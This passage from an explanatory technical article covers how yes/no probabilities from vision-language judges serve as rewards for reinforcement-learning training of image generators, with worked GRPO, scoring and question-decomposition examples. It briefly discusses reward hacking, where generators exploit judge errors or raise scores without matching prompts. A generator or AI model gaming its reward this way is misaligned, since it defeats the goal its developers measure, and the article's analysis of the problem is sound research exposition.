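# Yes-probabilities from vision-language models as rewards for training image generators, and how question-based rewards fail

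## What does a reader need to know about training image generators with a judge?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes pictures, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. A vision-language model, which takes an image and text together and replies in text, can act as the judge that scores the pictures. One method splits the prompt into yes/no questions, gives the judge each question along with the picture, and computes the score from the probability the judge assigns to "yes". The score can be misleading if a question gives away its own answer, if the judge leans towards "yes" whatever the picture shows, or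 if the generator learns to make pictures that score highly without matching the prompt.

### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, two closely related designs that learn to turn random noise into images. Flow matching is the simpler to describe. For each training example, the software takes an image from the collection, draws a field of random noise of the same size, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

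blend = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

The network receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and has to predict the noise minus the image. This difference, called the velocity, is the direction in which the blend moves as t grows. Training reduces the squared error of the prediction. Many different pairs of image and noise could have produced the same blend, so the best possible prediction is an average over all of them, as *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains.

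Generating a picture runs the blend in reverse:

1. The software draws pure noise, which corresponds to t = 1.
2. The network takes in the noisy picture, t and an encoding of the prompt, and predicts a velocity.
3. The software moves the picture a short way against that velocity, which leaves it slightly less noisy, and lowers t.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until t reaches 0 and a clean picture remains.

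*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes each denoising step as a move towards the average of the clean images that fit the current noisy one. Early on, that average is a vague arrangement of colours, and it sharpens as the noise decreases. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model used in many of these experiments, takes 40 such steps by default.

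This procedure doesn't check the finished picture against the prompt. The prompt is an input to the network, but the training loss measures only how well the network predicts velocities on captioned images. A picture with three dogs can still look much like the training data when the prompt asked for four. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) was early to contrast ordinary training, which matches a distribution of data, with its own aim of training directly for a goal such as agreement with the prompt.

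The gap persists in strong systems. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested generators with prompts about coloured circles, squares and triangles, and checked the images with a program that measures pixels. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 solved 87% of the 10,000 main tasks, with accuracy falling from 98% on the simplest fifth to 66% on the most complex fifth. The best open-weight model, FLUX.2-dev, solved 19% overall. On a harder set of 720 tasks, the best result was 21.4%, from GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. The scenes are artificial and an image fails if it breaks any requirement, so these rates do not carry over to everyday prompts. The decline with complexity is more useful, because it suggests checking requirements one at a time.

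### One GRPO update

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the system being trained, viewed as something that assigns probabilities to its possible choices. Here the policy is the image generator. A *sample* is one output drawn from the policy, in this case a finished picture together with the steps that produced it. The *reward* is the number given to that sample. Black and colleagues (2023) treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step the generator starts from a noisy picture and chooses a slightly cleaner one, and the reward comes only after the last step.

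Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first devised for language models, turns rewards into changes to the network by comparing samples from the same prompt. The algorithm draws a group of images for one prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Jev Rewards*, use 12 images per group, and Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGRPO*, use 14. Each image receives a reward, and the algorithm converts it into an *advantage*:

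advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a group has four images with rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7. The squared distances from the mean are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.141.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.2 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
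| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.41 |

(Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation. The advantages of A and D are then ±1.22.)

For every denoising step of every image, the algorithm divides the step's probability under the current network by its probability under the version that drew the image. It multiplies this ratio by the image's advantage and adjusts the network's weights to increase the sum of these products. This makes the steps that produced image A more probable and those that produced D less probable, while B and C contribute nothing. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1 in a single update. Many versions also subtract a penalty, the KL divergence, that grows as the generator drifts from its original behaviour, though Huang and colleagues set this penalty to zero.

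Adding the same amount to all four rewards does not change the advantages, so a judge that scores every image in a group 0.05 too high does no harm in this step. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between rewards, whether they reflect differences between the images or only noise in the judge's scores. For example, rewards of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 give exactly the same advantages as the rewards in the table.

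The signal is also coarse, because standard GRPO gives every step of an image the same advantage, even though early steps settle the layout and late ones the details. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) discusses this weakness at length. A reward built from ten separate questions has the same problem, since the update receives only their combined value.

### Why the sampler needs randomness

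The generation procedure described above is random only in its starting noise, so the same noise and prompt always produce the same picture. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why GRPO is hard to use with such a sampler. First, the update needs the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation when the current picture fully determines the next. Second, reinforcement learning improves by trying alternatives, and a sampler with no randomness after the starting noise tries few of them.

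Their remedy adds a little noise at every step and corrects the step's direction to compensate, so the overall distribution of pictures at each noise level stays the same. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes that chance then enters along the whole path as well as at the start. Each step becomes a draw from a bell curve around the predicted next picture, so its probability is easy to calculate. The amount of noise needs tuning. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, a setting of 0.1 slowed learning, 0.7 worked best, and far larger values damaged the pictures so badly that the reward was zero. In the same experiments, cutting the denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

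With these changes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about counts, colours and positions. A large gain there is unsurprising, because an object detector grades GenEval and the training reward came from the same kind of detector check. Results on a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, are more informative. The score for positions in the picture plane, which the reward covered, rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for textures, which it did not cover, fell slightly from 0.734 to 0.724.

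Later methods show that training an image generator with rewards doesn't always require the added randomness. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains on the forward process instead. It adds noise to finished pictures, as in ordinary training, and uses the rewards to move the network's velocity predictions towards the better pictures and away from the worse ones.

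### What a judge computes

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit is higher for tokens more likely to come next. To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held only "Yes", "No" and "The", with logits 2, 1 and −1, the next-token probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Normally the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

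A vision-language model does the same with an image in its input. An encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which the network processes alongside the text tokens. Given a photograph and the question "Is there a dog in the picture? Answer Yes or No", the model produces logits for the first token of its answer, and software can compute the probability of "Yes" from them without generating any text. The result, usually rescaled so that the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to one, is the *yes-probability*. An earlier metric, VQAScore, used such a probability to rate how well an image fits a whole prompt.

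### Where rewards come from

A judge is one of several sources of reward. An older one is the learned preference score. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of images and fit a model whose scores predict which image people pick. PickScore is a public example. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one, trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of different models. Such scores track general appeal well, but Ban and colleagues argue that they largely fail to measure whether an image includes every object its prompt requested.

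Detectors and text readers measure narrower things. Flow-GRPO's counting reward is 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects, so an image with three giraffes gets 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. When the prompt specifies the text on a sign, a text reader extracts the letters from the image, and the reward falls with each character that differs from the target. Li, Han and colleagues replaced the detector with fixed rules about pixels. All these checks are easy to audit, but each works only where somebody has written a rule, and none covers a prompt such as "a tired waiter leaning on a bar that has just closed".

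Vision-language judges are attractive for such prompts because any requirement that fits into a sentence can become a question. In 2023, Black and colleagues used feedback from a vision-language model in place of human labels. Researchers disagree about whether to adapt the judge. Huang and colleagues use a general model unchanged, arguing that fine-tuning it on human preferences would narrow the range of images it can assess. Li, Wu and colleagues train theirs on 2,477 examples with yes/no labels, for a task in which generated people and objects must match reference photographs. Either way, the judge makes mistakes. Li, Han and colleagues built their pixel rules because learned evaluators make errors when judging the things that following a prompt depends on, and generators trained on those evaluators exploit the errors.

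*Reward hacking* means that a generator raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on preference scores alone, the scores kept rising after image quality had levelled off and begun to fall.

In Visual Jev, the set-up of Li, Wu and colleagues, a prompt might ask for a particular person to hold a particular dog, with reference photographs of both. Before training, GPT-5.4 writes a list of questions for each prompt, about eight on average, such as whether the person is the right one, whether the dog is the right one, and whether that person is holding that dog. The generator draws 12 candidate pictures. For each picture, the judge, a small model called Qwen3.5-4B, takes the questions one at a time, and the software reads a yes-probability for each. The mean of these probabilities is the picture's reward. GRPO converts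 the 12 rewards into advantages and uses them to update the generator, while the questions and the judge stay fixed. DVReward, the reward in Huang and colleagues' AlphaGRPO, is computed the same way, except that it adds questions about visual quality and combines the answers with a different formula.

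## How does a judge's "yes" become a number?

To get a yes-probability, the software stops the judge at the point where its answer would begin:

1. The software places the image, the question and an instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No" in the judge's chat format, ending with the marker that opens the reply.
2. The judge processes this input once, and the software reads the logits at the answer position.
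3. A formula converts them into one number between 0 and 1.

Reading the probability of "yes" takes little computation. Huang and colleagues count about 20 extra input tokens and one output token for each question in AlphaGRPO, because all the questions about a picture reuse the computation for the picture itself. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, could not use it with GPT-4 with vision because OpenAI's interface did not expose those probabilities.

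The input format also matters. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) trains a generator directly on a judge's answers. It keeps the question template that the judge's developers used in training, because vision-language models are sensitive to such details. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open judge, gave worse results when they removed the standard opening text about a helpful assistant.

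### Two formulas for the same answer

VQAScore is the metric that Lin and colleagues introduced. It puts the whole prompt into a fixed question: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." For the prompt "the moon is over the cow", the judge has to say whether the figure shows exactly that. The score is the probability of "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

This probability is a share of the entire vocabulary, so it also depends on the logits of tokens other than "Yes" and "No". (The published code also multiplies in the probability that the answer ends after "Yes", which has only a marginal effect.)

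AlphaGRPO and Visual Jev ask about one requirement at a time, and both compare "yes" with "no" alone:

yes-probability = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

P(yes) and P(no) have the same denominator, the sum over the whole vocabulary, so it cancels. Write z(yes) and z(no) for the two logits. Then

yes-probability = e^z(yes) ÷ (e^z(yes) + e^z(no)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(z(yes) − z(no)))

The last expression is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98. The result depends only on this difference, so adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change it.

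The two formulas can disagree about which picture is better. Suppose a judge produces these probabilities for two pictures made from the same prompt:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| P(yes) | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| P(no) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| All other tokens | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Share of the whole vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Share of "yes" and "no" only | 0.80 | 0.69 |

With picture A, a quarter of the probability goes to tokens such as "The" or "There", which would open a full sentence. The whole-vocabulary formula scores B higher, while the two-way formula scores A higher. Neither ranking is obviously right. The judge gives "yes" four times the probability of "no" for picture A, but a sentence beginning with "The" could have given either answer. The two-way formula leaves out the probability of such sentences. It would still return 0.80 if "yes" had a probability of 0.04, "no" had 0.01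 and everything else had 0.95, so it makes sense to check the combined probability of the two words.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that this is a practical problem. They used Winoground, whose items each contain two pictures and two easily confused captions. An item counts towards the "group score" only if the metric picks the right picture for each caption and the right caption for each picture. If "yes" and "no" held all the probability, ranking by a high P(yes) or by a low P(no) would give the same order and the same score. For CLIP-FlanT5, a judge that Lin and colleagues trained, the scores were close, at 46.0% and 46.3%. But when the question asked for "correct or wrong", ranking by a high P(correct) gave 18.0% and ranking by a low P(wrong) gave 36.0%, so a varying share of the probability must have gone to other answers.

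This comparison did not include the two-way formula, so it doesn't show which formula is better. It does support asking for a plain yes or no. Rewording the rest of the question had less effect on CLIP-FlanT5, whose group score stayed between 40.8% and 46.5% over 16 versions. LLaVA-1.5's score ranged from 18.2% to 35.0%. A yes-probability therefore depends on both the judge and the wording, and it isn't safe to compare raw values across different judges or wordings.

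A judge fine-tuned on the two-way number can still give probability to tokens other than "yes" and "no". In Visual Jev, the training loss depends only on the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, so it does not penalise the judge for doing this.

### What a graded number adds

Rounding each yes-probability to 1 or 0 before using it as the reward would often leave GRPO with no differences between pictures to learn from. If there is one question and every picture in a group gets a "yes", all the rewards equal 1. Each reward minus the group mean is then zero, so no picture has an advantage over any other, and the generator learns nothing from the group. The same happens when every answer is "no".

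Graded numbers break these ties. Suppose the judge's most likely answer is "yes" for each of four pictures, with yes-probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.094, so the advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60.

Huang and colleagues give a pair of pictures for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". They asked Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the judge they later used in training, whether the tree partially hides the bench. The picture that got this wrong scored 0.592 and the one that got it right scored 0.914. With a cut-off at 0.5, both would have counted as "yes", which is wrong for the first picture, but the correct picture still scored higher. This is only one pair, chosen as an illustration.

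Lin and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale. On Winoground, CLIP-FlanT5 had a group score of 46.0% when they used the probability of "Yes", and 15.3% when they only checked whether the judge's written answer was "Yes". On EqBen, a similar benchmark, the scores were 47.9% and 21.4%. Much of the gap comes from ties, because with only two possible scores, an item can count only if the judge answers correctly for all four combinations of picture and caption. Random graded scores almost never tie, so they would reach 16.7%.

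These benchmarks test a judge on finished images. Huang and colleagues tested the judge's number as a training reward. They trained BAGEL, an open model that can read and generate both text and images, once with graded answers and once with answers rounded to 0 or 1. They then tested both trained versions on GenEval and on TIIF-Bench, which measures instruction following with short and long versions of its prompts.

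| BAGEL | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| Trained with 0/1 answers | 79.0 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| Trained with graded answers | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

Graded answers scored 0.1 points lower on short prompts, but 0.6 higher on long prompts and 1.1 higher on GenEval. Huang and colleagues call this a clear advantage, which seems too strong. They report one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell whether the differences come from the reward or from chance. In another of their experiments, adding a very small penalty (weight 0.001) for drifting from the original model changed the same three scores by similar amounts (+0.3, −0.8 and −0.9). The largest improvement in the table was on short prompts, and almost all of it occurred with either kind of answer.

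The difference is probably so much smaller here than on Winoground because of the number of questions. Winoground tests one answer per picture and caption, whereas AlphaGRPO often asks several dozen questions about each picture. Even if every answer is 0 or 1, the average over twenty questions can take 21 different values, so pictures in a group will rarely all tie. If this explanation is right, graded answers should matter most for rewards with few questions, though neither experiment tests that directly.

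Graded answers also have a drawback. When every picture in a group meets every requirement, 0/1 answers correctly produce no update. Graded answers of 0.97 and 0.98 still produce advantages, because GRPO divides the small differences between them by the group's standard deviation, which is also small. The generator then learns to make pictures that get a higher yes-probability from the judge. Those pictures may show the right object more clearly, or they may change in ways nobody wanted.

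### Confidence, calibration and degree

Li and colleagues, who built Visual Jev, describe the yes-probability as relative support for "yes". They add that rescaling the scores for the two answers so that they sum to one does not make the result calibrated. A yes-probability of 0.8 therefore may not mean an 80% chance that the picture meets the requirement.

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often "yes" is the true answer. Suppose people check all the picture-question pairs to which it gives about 0.8. If the true answer is "yes" for 80% of them, the judge is calibrated at that level. If it is "yes" for only 60%, the judge is overconfident there. Huang and colleagues call their scoring a "calibrated verification process", but the formula they use only rescales two probabilities and doesn't compare them with correct answers, as calibration requires.

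The Brier score is a common way to compare yes-probabilities with true answers. It is the average of (p − y)² over all the questions, where p is the yes-probability and y is the true answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better. A yes-probability of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the true answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no", so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25.

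The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell good pictures from bad ones, which matters more for a reward. On a test set where half the true answers are "yes", a judge that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for training. Another judge gives 0.60 whenever the requirement holds and 0.55 whenever it fails. Its Brier score is about 0.23, barely better than the first judge's 0.25, but it always ranks the pictures correctly. If the reward has only one question, GRPO turns 0.60 and 0.55 into exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0.

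When a reward combines several questions, poor calibration can change which requirements the generator learns to meet, even if the judge ranks pictures correctly on every question. Suppose the judge's answers range from 0.1 to 0.9 on whether there is a dog, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 on whether the dog is brown. If the reward is the average of the two, the colour will hardly affect it.

Training a judge on labelled answers can improve its calibration. Li and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, a loss that equals −log p when the correct label is "yes" and −log(1 − p) when it is "no". On average this loss is lowest when p equals the true frequency of "yes", so it pushes the judge towards calibration on pictures like those in its training set. But they chose the final version of the judge by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases. The chosen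 version reached 95.24% on 936 test examples. Balanced accuracy depends only on whether the yes-probability is above or below 0.5, so it is the same whether the judge gives 0.51 or 0.99, even though the resulting rewards are very different. The Brier score, which Li and colleagues also use, does reflect that difference. Any such test also measures the judge on a fixed set of pictures, while the generator's pictures change during training.

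A yes-probability doesn't measure how close a picture comes to meeting the prompt either. If the prompt asks for four dogs, a judge that clearly sees three should give a yes-probability near zero, just as it should for a picture with no dogs. The counting reward in Flow-GRPO, by contrast, gives 0.75 for three dogs out of four. A middling yes-probability may come from a picture with four dogs that overlap and are hard to count, in which case it reflects the judge's uncertainty, even though the picture fully meets the requirement.

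*Dual-Process Image Generation* interprets the probability more generously, as "the extent to which the control was satisfied". Some evidence supports this reading when the question covers a whole prompt. Lin and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well images from six generators matched 527 prompts. The ratings had a correlation of about 0.47 with VQAScore using CLIP-FlanT5. A prompt with several parts can be partly satisfied, and the judge's probability of "yes" may well fall as more parts go wrong. However, the correlation is moderate, and it provides little evidence about atomic questions, many of which have no state between yes and no.

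### Turning the number into a win rate

Raw yes-probabilities are also awkward to combine with other rewards. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to train generators on VQAScore together with a human-preference score and an aesthetic score, but the three scores have different ranges. Their method, CaPO, first converts each score into a win rate, the chance that a picture would beat another picture made from the same prompt by the same untrained generator.

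For VQAScore, they estimate the chance that a picture with score s beats a picture with score s′ as

s ÷ (s + s′)

One method generates 16 pictures for each prompt and replaces each picture's original score with a new reward, its average win rate against the other 15. A picture's win rate against another is its own score divided by the sum of the two scores. With just three pictures that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the best one has a win rate of 0.60 against the middle one and 0.75 against the worst, so its reward is 0.675. The others receive 0.533 and 0.292.

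Lee and colleagues say that this formula is an approximation. "Calibrated" here means that the scores share a common scale, and nobody checks the win rates against human choices. The win rate depends on the ratio of the two scores, so a difference between two bad pictures can count for much more than an equal difference between two good ones. A picture that scores 0.02 has a win rate of 0.67 against one that scores 0.01, while a picture that scores 0.99 has a win rate of barely more than 0.50 against one that scores 0.98.

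CaPO trains on pairs of pictures instead of using GRPO. With a single reward, it takes the pictures with the highest and lowest rewards for each prompt and trains the generator to favour the better one by an amount that reflects the gap between the two rewards. IPO, an older method, trains on the same kind of pairs but sets every gap to 1, so comparing the methods is another test of whether graded information helps.

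Lee and colleagues ran this test on Stable Diffusion XL, an open generator, with VQAScore as the only reward. CaPO, the graded version, again did slightly better than IPO. Its pictures had a higher VQAScore than the original generator's in 53.2% of comparisons, against 51.9% for IPO. Both figures are close to 50%, even though the generator was trained to raise VQAScore. When the aesthetic score was the reward instead, the trained generator's pictures scored higher on it in 83.1% of comparisons.

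### Sending the answer back as a gradient

GRPO and CaPO use only the final number from the judge. The judge is itself a neural network, though, so software can also compute how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of "yes". *Dual-Process Image Generation* passes this information back to the generator. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted answer. For a one-word answer this is

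loss = −log P("Yes" | image, question)

This is the logarithm of a whole-vocabulary probability like the one in VQAScore, with the sign reversed. The loss is 0.69 when the probability is 0.5 and approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. One training step works as follows:

1. The generator makes a picture, and the software adds some noise to it.
2. The generator predicts the clean picture from the noisy one in a single step, so that the judge has something it can interpret.
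3. The judge receives this prediction and the question, and the software computes the loss.
4. The software traces the loss backwards through the judge, then through the predicted picture, and into the generator. It adjusts a small set of added weights there and leaves the judge unchanged.

A GRPO update is based on which of the generator's pictures scored higher. The gradient through the judge also indicates which changes to a picture would raise the score, so it can teach the generator to produce things it would almost never produce by chance, such as a pen that looks bent where it enters a cup of water. The method requires a judge whose weights are available and enough memory to backpropagate through it.

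The main test used CommonsenseT2I, a benchmark of 150 pairs of prompts that leave something obvious unsaid. GPT-4o wrote the questions, an open model called Idefics2 was the judge during training, and GPT-4o graded the final pictures. Training raised the score of FLUX.1 schnell, a fast open generator, from 24.4% correct to 44.5%. Having GPT-4o spell out the prompts in more detail raised the untrained generator's score more, to 50.7%, and doing both raised it to 62.0%. However, with detailed prompts the score for animal behaviour fell from 70.8% to 66.7%.

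Each run of the gradient method takes at most three minutes on one large GPU, but it trains a separate set of weights for one prompt, one question and one wanted answer. AlphaGRPO trains a single generator on 19,500 prompts to improve it on prompts it has never seen. The gradient method's short runs therefore don't show that it would take less compute to train a generator that improves on unseen prompts.

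## How is a prompt turned into questions?

AlphaGRPO trains on 19,500 prompts, too many to write questions for by hand, so a language model writes them. It writes a list for each prompt before training starts, and the judge answers the same list for every picture made from that prompt. If the list leaves out a requirement or includes it twice, the mistake affects every update that uses the prompt.

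### Splitting a sentence into facts

The usual method comes from TIFA, a metric that Yushi Hu and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-3 writes questions about details in the prompt, such as objects, colours and counts, along with the answers that a faithful picture should produce. A language model checks these question-answer pairs. A judge then answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

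Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, identified several faults in such lists. For the prompt "A chair in the corner on a boat", TIFA produced five questions:

1. Is there a chair in the corner?
2. Is this a boat?
3. What type of vehicle is this?
4. Is the chair in the corner?
5. Is the chair on the boat?

Questions 1 and 4 check the same thing, and so do questions 2 and 3. Question 1 also combines two facts, so a "no" could mean that the chair is missing or that it is in the wrong place.

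The method that Cho and colleagues propose, DSG, has four requirements. Each question should check a single fact. Together the questions should cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. No two questions should check the same fact. And if a question makes sense only when the answer to another is "yes", the list should record that link. A language model builds the list in three steps:

1. It breaks the prompt into short facts. An object is a fact by itself, such as (chair). An attribute comes with the object it describes, as in (red, cube), and a relation comes with both of its objects, as in (on, chair, boat). Features of the whole picture, such as bright lighting, also count as facts.
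2. It rewrites each fact as a yes/no question.
3. It lists which facts each fact depends on.

Cho and colleagues found that three separate steps worked better than one request for the whole list, because each step left room for more worked examples (over 20 instead of fewer than 10). Following the steps by hand for the boat prompt gives four questions:

| | Question | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a chair? | nothing |
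| 2 | Is there a boat? | nothing |
| 3 | Is the chair in the corner? | 1 |
| 4 | Is the chair on the boat? | 1 and 2 |

Suppose a picture matches the prompt except that the chair is in the middle of the boat's deck instead of the corner. It fails two of TIFA's five questions and scores 0.6, but fails only one of these four and scores 0.75. TIFA's duplicate question raises the corner's weight from a quarter of the score to two fifths, although nothing in the prompt makes the corner more important than the boat.

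Cho and colleagues measured these faults by having experts judge the questions for 30 prompts. The experts rated 96.5% of DSG's questions as atomic and 97.5% as unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% of TIFA's. VQ²A, another question-generation method from the same period, had fewer duplicates than TIFA (89.5% unique), but only 3.9% of its questions were atomic.

### Questions that depend on other questions

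DSG links its questions so that contradictory answers don't earn credit. For the prompt "A car playing soccer", a judge answered "no" to "Is there a car?" but "yes" to "Is the car playing soccer?". DSG counts the second answer as "no" because the first one is "no".

This rule raised agreement with people on individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8% for PaLI, the best of the three judges Cho and colleagues tested. Part of the gain may have come from their asking raters to mark questions about missing objects as invalid. The rule had almost no effect on the correlation between a picture's total score and people's overall ratings, which was 0.57 with or without it. It seems to help more with finding what went wrong in a picture than with scoring the picture as a whole.

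*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule in a training reward. Ban and colleagues later applied it to FLUX.2-dev, with checklists that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for 10,000 prompts from Arena users. The checklists contain 182,230 questions, an average of 18.2 per prompt, and the longest has 70. Gemini's instructions are close to DSG's requirements. Each question must check one visual attribute, every detail of the prompt must get a question, and no question may concern anything the prompt neither mentions nor implies. Questions about whether an object exists come first. Questions about the object's attributes depend on them, and a question about a relation between two objects depends on the existence questions for both.

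During training, the judge works through the checklist one level at a time. If an answer is "no", the software marks all the questions below it as "no" without asking them. The final reward is the share of all questions with a "yes", so it does not use yes-probabilities.

The rule can also magnify a judge's mistake. One published checklist, for a round, ultra-modern YouTube channel logo, has eight questions. The first is whether the image is a logo, and the questions about its round shape, space theme, science theme and sophisticated look all depend on it. If the judge wrongly decides that the image is not a logo, the image fails these five questions and can score at most 3/8, even if it meets every requirement.

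### Keeping the right things together

Links between questions do not guarantee that separate facts hold for the same object. The atomic questions for the prompt "A man in a red hat holds a dog" include "Is the man wearing a red hat?" and "Is the man holding a dog?". If a picture shows two men, one with the hat and the other with the dog, a judge could reasonably answer "yes" to both. The question "Is the man in the red hat holding a dog?" would catch the error, but it checks more than one fact.

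Visual Jev accepts this trade-off because the people and objects in its pictures have to match reference photographs. Li and colleagues therefore make identity part of the question. The correct answer to "Does the reference person hold the reference dog?" is "yes" only if the person and the dog both match their reference photographs and the person is holding that dog.

The table shows what this does to the reward, assuming that the judge answers three questions correctly with 0 or 1:

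| Picture | Right person present? | Right dog present? | Does the reference person hold the reference dog? | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right person holds the right dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The right person holds another dog, with the right dog nearby | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The right person holds another dog, and the right dog is missing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

If the third question were only "Is a person holding a dog?", the second picture would score 1.00. The person and the dog are both present, so neither parent question fails and DSG's links would not lower the score.

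Each question that GPT-5.4 writes must make sense on its own, so it names the references it concerns. It must also come from a requirement in the input, so it can't require the new picture to include a detail, such as a scarf, just because it appears in a reference photograph. Li and colleagues check the question lists for duplicates, wrong references and conflicts with the prompt, and they exclude or replace ambiguous tasks. The final set has 1,634 questions for 200 tasks.

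The identity condition is in the question's wording and in the labels used to train the judge. The judge gives one yes-probability for the whole question, rather than separate probabilities for the person, the dog and the act of holding that are then multiplied. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may not always apply the condition correctly. Identity also counts more than once, so in the last row of the table, the missing dog removes two thirds of the reward by making two answers wrong.

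### From words to visible evidence

Some words in a prompt are hard for a judge to check. DSG's questions for prompts that real users wrote for image generators include "is the art elegant?" and "is this image 8k". On these prompts, PaLI's answers matched people's only 47.6% of the time, compared with 87.9% on TIFA's prompts. People also disagreed with one another, so a better judge would not fully solve the problem.

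DVReward, the reward in AlphaGRPO, tries to avoid such questions by asking about visible signs. Huang and colleagues give the example of hot coffee. The language model should not write "Is the coffee hot?" but "Is there steam rising from the cup?". The full preparation runs as follows:

1. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open language model, writes the training prompts from a pool of objects, attributes and relations. There are 39 kinds of task, such as counting or spatial reasoning, with 500 prompts each. Easy, medium and hard prompts are in the ratio 3:5:2.
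2. A language model splits each prompt into semantic questions, which check what the prompt asks for.
3. It then writes quality questions about the objects found in step 2.
4. A filter removes questions that are not valid for evaluating a picture.
5. Huang and colleagues drop every prompt that has more than 50 questions, which excludes some of the most detailed prompts from training.

The semantic questions come in ten types:

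| Type | Prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Three camels and six clouds | Are there camels? |
| Count | Three camels and six clouds | Are there six clouds? |
| Attribute | A blue vial is not glowing | Is the vial blue? |
| Negative | A blue vial is not glowing | Is the vial not glowing? |
| Action | A red squirrel holds a bottle | Is the squirrel holding the bottle? |
| Spatial | A platform is above a bag | Is the platform above the bag? |
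| Environment | A red fox moves across the snow | Is there snow? |
| Text | A melon in front of a sign that says LONDON | Does the sign say LONDON? |
| Style | A cat in a painterly style | Is the image in a painterly style? |
| Viewpoint | A close-up of a journal page | Is this a close-up view? |

The quality questions cover geometry, anatomy, texture, lighting, physics, legible text, overall aesthetics and coherence (objects do not melt into each other or break apart). For "A blue ship moves through the sky", the language model wrote three semantic questions (whether there is a ship, whether it is blue and whether it is moving through the sky) and five quality questions. The quality questions include whether the hull is plausible and whether the light on the ship fits the sky. The paper does not give the language model's instructions, the filter's rules or an error rate for the finished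 questions.

Asking about a sign of a property, such as steam for heat, can penalise faithful pictures. The steam question correctly rejects a picture of iced coffee, but hot coffee often shows no visible steam in a photograph. If the generator makes four believable pictures of hot coffee and only one has visible steam, GRPO favours that one on this question, even though the other three are just as faithful. Over many updates, the generator could learn to put steam on every hot drink. DSG would not have allowed the question, since its instructions forbid facts that the prompt does not explicitly describe. This avoids the mistake, but the judge must then answer "Is the coffee hot?", which is hard to tell from a picture. Huang and colleagues do not report how often such signs agree with the properties they replace.

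### What the lists leave out and count twice

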